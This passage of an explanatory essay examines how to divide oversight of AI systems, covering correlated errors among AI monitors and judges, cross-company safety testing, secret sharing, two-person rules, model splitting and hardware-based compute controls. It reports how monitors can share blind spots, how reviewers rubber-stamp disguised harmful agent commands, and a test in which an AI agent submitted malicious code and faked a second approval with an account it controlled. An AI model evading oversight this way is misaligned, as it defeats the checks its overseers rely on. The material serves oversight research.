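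Extra judges may still be useful despite these results. Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, because finding the best member requires knowing the right answers. Majority voting is also only one way to use a panel. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 91% of those. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time. A grid operator could therefore call in a person whenever a judge dissents. But in Kohli's test that would have sent about two-thirds of the items to a person, and 9% of the unanimous verdicts would still have been wrong. Nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

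### Finding models that really differ

Since a company's name says little about a model's errors, researchers have looked for better guides. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together, in the way that a computer shrinks a file. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of response *x*, and *xy* is the two responses joined end to end, the distance between them is

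(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

For example, two responses might each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined file compresses to about 2,000 bytes and the distance is 1. If they share many patterns, it might compress to 1,400 bytes, for a distance of 0.4. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the characters in each response and repeated the calculation. This let them remove the part of the distance that came only from the responses' length or mix of characters.

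Models that were further apart on the adjusted measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers controlled for the adjusted measure. Two monitors that express different opinions may therefore still overlook the same flaws.

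The researchers also used the measure to choose groups of five models. Under a majority vote, the 200 most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally accurate models. When at least four of the five had to agree, the varied groups answered fewer questions but were no more reliable on the ones they answered. Tieman and Markou think the gains are small partly because existing models differ so little, even across 20 suppliers. They suspect that companies use similar training data and designs, and may train their models on each other's outputs.

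A regulator can use this method without an answer key, which nobody has for new changes to the grid. Gorbett and colleagues offer another such test. They present a model with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. For the grid, the two statements could be that a change lets the system alter settings without review and that it does not.

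The test gives only a minimum for the errors two models share. On three of the datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it found between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. It cannot detect cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one. To find those, the regulator would need old changes with known faults or a more accurate judge.

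### Do AI judges favour their own kind?

People also argue for a different supplier because they worry that a monitor will go easy on a system from its own company. Experiments do show something that looks like favouritism. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key, the judges gave weaker models better marks than they deserved, especially when the judge and the model it graded came from the same company.

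Goel and colleagues found that this leniency extends to any model that resembles the judge. They had nine judges grade answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. One judge, the largest of the Qwen2.5 models they tested, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy.

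A judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would give, so if it shares the other model's mistake, it will mark the mistake as correct. This kind of self-preference doesn't require loyalty. It comes largely from shared errors, so changing suppliers only helps if the new monitor makes different errors. AI models might also protect one another deliberately, but that would be a form of collusion.

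Kim and colleagues' judges made the opposite error with models better than themselves and scored them too low, because a judge cannot recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. If the grid's AI system is more capable than a competitor's monitor, the monitor may misjudge sound repairs and block them.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

Companies have interests even if their models do not. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the models' safeguards for the tests and published their results at the same time.

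OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported both strengths and weaknesses. The Claude models were the best at obeying the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On hard factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least.

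Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattering users, protecting themselves, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned, and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that o3 and o4-mini were broadly in line with Anthropic's own models.

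Each company published both faults and favorable results from its tests of the other's models. But the exercise was voluntary and covered models that were already on sale, and neither company could have stopped the other from releasing a model. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though it valued some unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing.

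A company knows its own models best, so the tests it brings may suit those models and miss weaknesses peculiar to a competitor's. For some tests in the exercise, OpenAI reused conversations that its staff had developed to break OpenAI's own models. Claude did well on these, but OpenAI acknowledged that Claude may have other weaknesses that the conversations didn't cover.

The companies have since come close to agreeing on a further arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

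### A competitor's reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet

Occasional testing is less demanding than permanent monitoring. If a competitor's monitor could block changes to the grid software, every false alarm would make the first company look unreliable and might win the competitor its next contract. The competitor could exploit this without lying, by setting the monitor to flag anything slightly unusual or by neglecting to check the alarms that turned out to be mistaken.

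The 2025 exercise shows how easily this could happen. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until staff noticed that the automated grader had made mistakes. After they allowed for these, the models performed about equally. OpenAI looked for the errors and reported them, but a company with more to gain from a bad result might have stopped at the first score.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, opposed interests are most useful when nobody can forge the evidence, which suggests a remedy. The competitor's monitor could be required to name a specific fault, which the auditor would then try to reproduce on the simulated grid. The operator could pay the competitor for confirmed faults and charge it for false alarms. This would work well for faults that show up in the simulation, but less well for complaints that a change gives the AI system too much authority.

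Competitors may also have reasons to say too little about each other's faults. Two companies that test each other's models both know that harsh criticism may be met with the same. If a fault is common across the industry, a company that exposes it in a competitor's model invites questions about its own, and this will happen more often as their models become more alike. For grid operators, a supplier that sells monitors but no competing AI system might be a better choice, although its income would depend on its customers, which raises the same question as paying independent auditing firms.

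### What the monitor's supplier would see

OpenAI tested Claude through the same public interface that customers use. A working monitor would need to see much more, including the company's unreleased code, the AI system's reasoning and any weak points in the grid. Anthropic has already redacted evidence from METR's published findings because the evidence could help other developers, and Anthropic would presumably be even more careful if the overseer were one of those developers.

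Withholding information from a competitor's monitor can easily cancel the benefit of using a different supplier. In the earlier example, where two overseers each miss 10% of harmful changes, both miss 4.2% of the changes at the correlation for models from the same family, and 3.3% at the lower correlation for different families. But if the competitor's monitor misses 15% because it cannot see everything, the share that both miss rises to 4.3%, slightly more than with a second monitor from the company's own family.

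The grid operator could avoid some of this conflict by running the competitor's monitor on its own machines and sending nothing back to the supplier. That would also stop the supplier from training its next monitor on the AI system's outputs, since such training could make the monitor more like the system. Open models are the easiest to run this way. Phi-4, Laddha and colleagues' best judge, is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. But Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer to compare with each solution, which a monitor on the grid would not have. The operator could also fit probes to an open monitor, since they read the monitor's internal state and not that of the system it oversees.

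## Can control be divided so that nobody can act alone?

Dividing the grid's signing key among the three overseers would stop any one person from installing a change alone.

### How to split a key

The obvious way to divide control is to split a key between two people. If each holds ten digits of a 20-digit key, either has only ten digits left to guess, and the key is lost if either loses their half. Physical locks avoid both problems but soon become impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that those five cannot open and everyone else can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

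Shamir's own method gives each person a single number. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of the grid's three overseers should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The company's share is *f*(1) = 10, the auditor's is *f*(2) = 2 and the regulator's is *f*(3) = 5. The key is *f*(0), which nobody receives.

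Any two points determine the line. The company's share is 10 and the auditor's, one step later, is 2. The change is −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so going back one step from 10 gives 7. The company and the regulator get the same answer because their shares differ by −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step.

The holder of one share knows no more about the key than an outsider does, and no amount of computing power would help. The company knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but if the key were 0 the slope would be 10, and if the key were 4 the slope would be 6. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number so large that guessing is hopeless. For a quorum of three they use a parabola instead of a line, and for a quorum of *t* a polynomial of degree *t* − 1.

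The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key. If the new slope is 5, the shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the company's old share and the auditor's new one would draw a line through 10 and 6 and get the wrong key, 3.

Some holders can have more shares than others. If signing requires three shares, and the regulator holds two while the company and the auditor hold one each, the regulator cannot sign alone, but the other two cannot sign without it.

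### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir suggested that a company could use this method to sign cheques. Three executives would insert their cards into a device, which would rebuild the key, sign the cheque and destroy the key. But the whole key would briefly exist in one place, and anyone who had tampered with the device could copy it.

Threshold signatures, developed later, avoid this. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into the same signature the whole key would have produced.

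The same small numbers show why this is possible. On the line above, the key equals twice the company's share (10) minus the auditor's share (2), since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose signing a file means multiplying the key by a number computed from the file, say 4. With the whole key, the signature would be 7 × 4 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. The company and the auditor can each compute part of this signature without revealing their shares. The company computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 modulo 11, and the auditor computes −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3. The two parts add up to 6, the correct signature.

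In this toy version, anyone could recover the key by dividing the signature by 4. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that computers can do quickly but cannot feasibly undo.

Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. To prevent that, each holder can draw a random line and send every other holder a different point on it. Each holder then adds up the points they received and one from their own line. The totals lie on a new line, whose value at zero is a key that nobody has seen.

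### How many holders should have to agree?

Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal when "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests must cooperate", which describes rival overseers well. He also warned that giving everyone a veto can paralyse a group. If any action needs the approval of *t* out of *n* holders, misuse requires *t* corrupt holders, and an action is blocked when *n* − *t* + 1 holders refuse or are absent.

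Suppose five people hold shares. Each is corrupt with a probability of 5% and unavailable with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If any three can sign, misuse is possible when at least three are corrupt. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the probability that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%. Adding the cases with four or five corrupt holders brings it to 0.12%. The other quorums work the same way:

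| Holders who must agree | Misuse possible | Action blocked by absences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five overseers to sign makes both misuse and blocked actions less likely than relying on a single holder, who would be corrupt 5% of the time and unavailable 10% of the time. Requiring all five makes misuse almost impossible but blocks two actions in five even when nobody objects. The grid has only three overseers. If any two of them can sign, misuse is possible 0.7% of the time and absences block 2.8% of actions, both much lower than with a single holder.

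As with monitors, these figures assume that the holders' risks are independent. If all five keep their shares in the same phone app, a flaw in it could expose every share at once. If that flaw accounts for one percentage point of each holder's 5% risk, the risk of misuse under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.12% to just over 1%.

### Nuclear keys and codes

Armed forces have divided control over nuclear weapons for decades. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second control centre must also send the launch command.

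Weapons based with allies were harder to control. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft, with only one American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe. These locks, known as permissive action links, prevent anyone who has the weapon from arming it without the code.

Some weapons could be used only if two governments agreed. Thor missiles, based in Britain from 1959 to 1963, had a British key to start the launch and an American key to arm the warhead. When American cruise missiles arrived in the 1980s, the British government decided against paying for a second key and relied on an understanding that any use would be a joint decision. With a key, Britain could have prevented a launch instead of only protesting if the United States broke the understanding.

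Nobody is publicly known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority. This is only weak evidence that the locks work, because few people may ever have tried, and much of the record is secret. Some evidence also suggests that the people who operate such controls weaken them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. In 2007, crews mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours, although several teams should have checked them.

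The two-person rule also applies only to carrying out a launch order, since the president alone can decide to launch. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a trainee launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Launch officers check that an order is genuine but are not supposed to judge whether it is wise. The grid's keyholders would provide much less protection if their employers gave them the same instructions.

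### Sharing control of a running system

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe shareable execution control, in which each party with a stake in an AI system controls some aspect of running it. The simplest version is a computer that needs several people's passwords before it starts.

They hope this could make developers less inclined to race each other. In their example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha could give Beta some control over how Alpha uses the technology, in exchange for similar control over Beta's use, so that neither would have to trust the other's promises.

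Critch and Krueger also warn that the parties might shut the system down so often that it is no longer worth sharing. If society comes to depend on the system, anyone who can shut it down can also use that power to make threats. They would therefore give the power only to secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable. They also see this concern as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would do widespread harm. An AI system that runs a power grid could easily become one. They leave open whether a shutdown should need everyone's consent or just one party's. The number of parties needed to stop a system can differ from the number needed to start it.

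Someone who controls the computer that performs a password check might remove the check and start the model. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest that the parties may want to hold physically separate parts of the system.

### Splitting the model itself

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Encryption can let several parties run a model together without any of them seeing the weights, but it greatly increases the computation required. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the increase at more than 1,000 times for one such method and more than 24 times for another, which ruled out training large models this way.

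Another proposal, which requires less computation, is to divide the model's layers among the parties. For example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust her layer. If either refuses, the model does not run.

But Bob might replace Alice's layer by training a new one. Martic and colleagues measure how hard this is by comparing two costs:

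hardness = cost of recovering the missing part / cost of training the original model

If the original model cost $100 million to train and the hardness is 0.1, Bob can escape Alice's veto by spending $10 million to retrain the missing part. Martic and colleagues removed layers from image classifiers and game-playing systems and retrained them. The difficulty of completing a system depended little on the number of missing weights and more on their type and location. Game-playing systems were harder to complete, partly because the attacker lacked the experience that the original system had trained on.

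Networks with shortcuts that carry information past some of their layers were easier to complete than networks without them. This is discouraging because today's language models also have such shortcuts. The measured difficulty is only an upper limit, since an attacker might find a faster way to retrain the missing part.

An attacker might also collect the parts one at a time. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider a model that many strangers train and run together, each holding one part. Someone who kept leaving and rejoining under new names could eventually gather every part. The proposed defence is to keep changing the parts so that the whole model works as before, but parts collected at different times don't fit together.

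For example, suppose one participant multiplies the input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. They then agree on a random number, say 2. The first participant multiplies 6 by it and gets 12, and the second divides 5 by it and gets 2.5. Together they still multiply the input by 30, but an attacker who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15. Real models use large grids of numbers called matrices instead of single numbers.

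Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to two small language models with almost no effect on their performance. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed one model by about 3%. An attacker who combined parts from different times needed at least 60% of the computing power required to train from scratch to make the result work. But the experiments simulated the participants on single machines, and the method assumes that most participants are honest.

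This method is less useful for oversight than it first seems. It was designed to let participants share the income from a model that none of them can take away. Several participants hold copies of each part, so the model keeps running when one of them leaves, and no one has the veto that Alice and Bob each had. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method also prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. So an arrangement that stops any single party from misusing a model can also stop a regulator from examining it. Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together.

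*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) proposes sharing the model's weights with tens of thousands of identifying "fingerprints" hidden in them. Anyone caught using the model without the community's approval would lose a deposit. This would deter people who care about the deposit, but it would not prevent misuse the way a divided key can.

### Two-person approval at AI companies

AI companies use a simpler arrangement to protect their weights. In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for two-party control of all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models, and compared it to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open. No employee would have permanent access to the most critical systems. Anyone who needed access would have to ask a coworker for it, give a reason, and accept a time limit.

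Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company's two-person rule works. An employee who wants access to model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists the rule. So does its August report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the blog rud.is. The August report redacts caveats about six of its ten main security controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule has exceptions.

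Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026, includes a goal to have comprehensive central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Such records could show who approved what, and whether the person who got access did what they had said they would. The roadmap does not mention two-person approval, but it sets out future goals rather than existing controls.

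Other developers also say they protect their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements shared by twelve companies' policies. But weight security includes many other measures, so a company can promise it without requiring two people to approve access.

A two-person approval rule gives less protection when any two people from a large group can satisfy it. Suppose any two of 20 engineers can authorise access, and an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each engineer's account, independently of the others. The chance that at least two accounts are compromised is 1.7%. Without the rule, the attacker would need only one account, and the chance of getting at least one is 18%. But if only two particular engineers could give approval, the chance of compromising both would be 0.01%. A company that wants the full benefit of the rule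 should keep the list of approvers short and accept more delays when they are away.

The rule makes a single stolen account less dangerous, but the Anthropic security standard that includes it does not cover "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines them as people who have permanent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the people who use the approval system, and Anthropic does not claim that its security would stop a determined employee among them.

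Both approvers also work for Anthropic. If the company's leaders wanted to misuse a model, they could presumably find two employees to approve it. The rule divides control within the company, whereas the grid's key would give outsiders a share. Doing the same for model weights would mean giving an auditor or a regulator a share of control that Anthropic could not revoke.

### What a key does not control

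A divided key controls a specific act, such as copying a model, starting it or installing an update. Similar keys could unlock AI chips. But a key can't be used to judge what the model does once it is running. In the grid example, the overseers need to sign the change that looks like routine tidying only once, and the AI system can then alter the grid's settings without further signatures. The overseers could also require the key for each change to the settings, but they would then have to sign many more requests, including urgent ones.

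People can also misuse a model without access to its weights. In April 2026, rud.is reports, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to get a password-like code for using its models. The code let them use several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which was open to them for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that nobody took any weights. Two-person approval for access to the weights did not stop the contractors, because Anthropic's own computers ran the models for them.

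The scheme can't control a copy of the weights once someone has stolen it. Unlike a nuclear weapon with a lock inside it, a stolen copy has no lock for the thief to defeat. Anthropic explained in 2025 that thieves could run the model on their own computers, without Anthropic's monitoring or safeguards. Encrypting the weights with a divided key helps protect them in storage, but computers normally have to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls those computers may be able to copy the decrypted weights.

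Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. The weights of a large model take up several terabytes. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to leave, which gives security staff time to notice.

Keyholders may also approve requests without looking at them. Anthropic's February report describes this problem among employees who review commands proposed by its coding agent. Even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant seem to get past them, probably because almost every command they see is harmless and they stop being careful. Most users also let the agent change code without asking. If the grid's overseers get hundreds of harmless requests for every harmful one, they too may start to approve requests out of habit.

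Two approvals do not always come from two people. rud.is describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an AI agent with internet access submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Physical security keys make this harder, because an AI system cannot easily physically use one. But a keyholder who lets an AI assistant handle routine signatures would remove that obstacle, and if several keyholders used the same assistant, a single system could give all the required approvals.

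## Who should control the computing power?

A thief who steals a model's weights still needs computers to run them, and training a new model takes far more. Governments could therefore divide control of computing power as well. Many later proposals build on the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

### Why chips are easier to control than software

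People can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free, and nobody can take back an algorithm once it is published. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can refuse to deliver them, and regulators can count them and work out how much computing they can do. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced chips, so a government that controls one of those companies controls a large part of the supply.

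Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, does about 300 trillion operations a second in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take 10,000 of these chips about 13 months. Rules for such chips need not affect phones or laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

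They also predicted that this kind of control would weaken. Better algorithms need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, each dollar buys more operations every year, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. But the most capable model may still need more compute than the last one, even as any particular ability gets cheaper.

Events since 2024 broadly fit this forecast. Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Chinese models have gained ground abroad through lower prices and better performance, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Low prices are only indirect evidence of low training costs, since a company can sell at a loss. Meanwhile, the largest models have grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to PBS News' *China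 says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). At one byte per parameter, their weights take up over two terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold. Yet Phi-4, the best judge in Laddha and colleagues' tests, runs on one graphics processor.

Controls on compute can reach large models much more easily than small ones, and small models can also be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. This was possible because Meta had published the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Controls on compute may therefore be most useful for lengthening the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and the day when many people can afford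 it.

### A joint laboratory or an inspection agency

Countries could share compute by putting it in a single international laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority. Members of an AI laboratory would see all the work, so they wouldn't have to guess what the others were building. But a country that supplied most of the chips might refuse to join if several small members could outvote it. If the laboratory were the only one allowed to train the most powerful models, it would also have no outside rival with an interest in exposing its mistakes.

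Another option is to leave the chips where they are and send inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international body that would register chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres, and monitor the production of security hardware. National intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres and report them, much as they do with nuclear technology.

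The nuclear comparison also shows the weakness of an inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 countries that takes most decisions by majority. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but each of the Council's five permanent members can veto any action. The United States and China are both permanent members, so if an AI agency worked the same way, either country could veto action over its own violations.

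Inspection might still be enough if countries gain nothing by cheating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple model of when countries would keep to an agreement. The agreement holds if a country that breaks out has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, believes that uncoordinated development has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and values victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If the existing balance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking out is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, or valued victory more highly, would then break out. The agreement therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as on how quickly inspectors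 catch cheating.

### A consortium with weighted votes

Intelsat, an international body founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests the same structure for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Forethought says governments should consider this structure, but does not claim that it would be better than a laboratory like CERN.

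Suppose five countries form such a consortium and hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes. A member can block a decision alone if its votes exceed 100 minus the threshold, because the others then cannot reach the threshold without it. The five members can vote yes or no in 32 combinations, and the last column shows how many of those approve a decision.

| Votes needed | Members with a veto | Smallest groups that can approve | Combinations that approve |
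|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 40 + 25; 40 + any two of the three smallest; all except the largest | 13 |
| 65 | The largest | 40 + 25; 40 + 15 + 10 | 11 |
| 80 | The two largest | 40 + 25 + 15; 40 + 25 + 10 + 10 | 5 |

Raising the threshold by just five votes, from 60 to 65, prevents the other four members from overruling the largest. Votes are also a poor guide to influence. At a threshold of 60, the member with 15 votes has exactly as much power as those with 10, despite its larger investment, because any two of the three can join the largest member to reach the threshold. At 65, the extra votes matter, since 40 + 15 + 10 is enough and 40 + 10 + 10 is not.

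Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* sets out a more detailed plan. Its main aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide everything alone under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need partners with about another 15% of the votes, but the other members, with 48% in total, could not overrule it.

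The leading country may refuse to join without such a large share. Whether the arrangement prevents a dictatorship depends on the threshold and on who physically holds the computers, since a government that lost a vote could seize a data centre on its own territory. The plan would therefore also distribute control over the compute and the model's weights.

Distributing the weights among countries gives more people a chance to steal them. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Splitting the weights so that no country holds a complete copy would help, but a country might be able to retrain the missing part, as with the divided models that Martic and colleagues studied.

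### Chips that obey several signatures

A vote means little if the country with the chips can ignore it. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss a more speculative idea, in which AI chips begin a large training run only after several parties have signed for it. Petrie and colleagues develop this into what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain the engineering. In the version that gives several countries control, it would work as follows:

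1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.
2. The guarantee processor compares the chip's work with a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and blocks work that breaks them.
3. To change the rules, someone writes a new version and the authorised parties sign it. The guarantee processor checks the signatures, ignores duplicates and strangers, and accepts the version only if at least *k* of the *n* parties have signed.
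4. The chip needs a new licence every few months. The licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, so an owner who ignores an update soon has a chip that does not run.
5. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the chip's secret keys. It can also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

The parties could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. Each has its own complete signing key, rather than a share of a divided key, so the signatures show who approved a change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that rewriting the whole system might require a larger majority than adjusting a limit within an agreed range.

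Enforcing a limit on training is hard because thousands of chips work on the same model, and the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result and its count to another, which does 1,000 more and sends back a new result with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two have done only 3,000. The guarantee processors therefore keep a separate count for each chip and pass the whole list along with the data.

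A developer could also stop just below the limit, save the model, and present the next stage as a new run. To slow this down, Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay before the chips can use outside data, such as the saved model. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, a developer would need about ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

### Rivals building each other's locks

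All this assumes that governments trust the guarantee processor, which another country may have made. Aarne and Petrie propose using the countries' suspicion of each other. In one design, everything passes through two processors, each built by a different bloc, and the device locks if their outputs disagree. A secret weakness in one processor would be useless without a matching weakness in the other. In another design, each bloc builds the enclosures around the other's chips, so both have a reason to make them hard to open. Countries outside the blocs could trust such devices as long as they believed the two blocs would not collude.

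Two processors cost more than one, perhaps 10% of the chip's price instead of 5%. They could also fail together if the specification that both blocs worked from were flawed.

An international body would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 5,000 chips, it would be over 99%. Sampling would therefore probably catch anyone preparing a large secret training run. But stealing a finished model may require only one compromised device, and the chance of testing that one is 0.1%.

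### How far the technology has come

When Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published their reports in 2025, a complete flexHEG was still a design, but some of its parts existed. Certain chips could already encrypt their work and prove which software they were running. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a small demonstration, made with the company Mithril Security, of how a developer could use such hardware to lease a confidential model to a customer it does not trust. This demonstration falls well short of enforcing rules from several governments across thousands of chips.

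Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished the biggest data centres. Their own estimates make this look unlikely for chips with the mechanism built in. They allowed one to four years to change all leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the switch would have finished at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster but less secure. They thought a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years, and that an outside project to build a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million.

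That is cheap next to a single large training run, but there has to be demand for the hardware. The designers hoped that US export rules would create it by requiring secure hardware in foreign data centres. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the Trump administration then promised to replace the rule they had in mind. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which supports the technology, calls for a publicly backed research programme instead.

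### Who holds the power now

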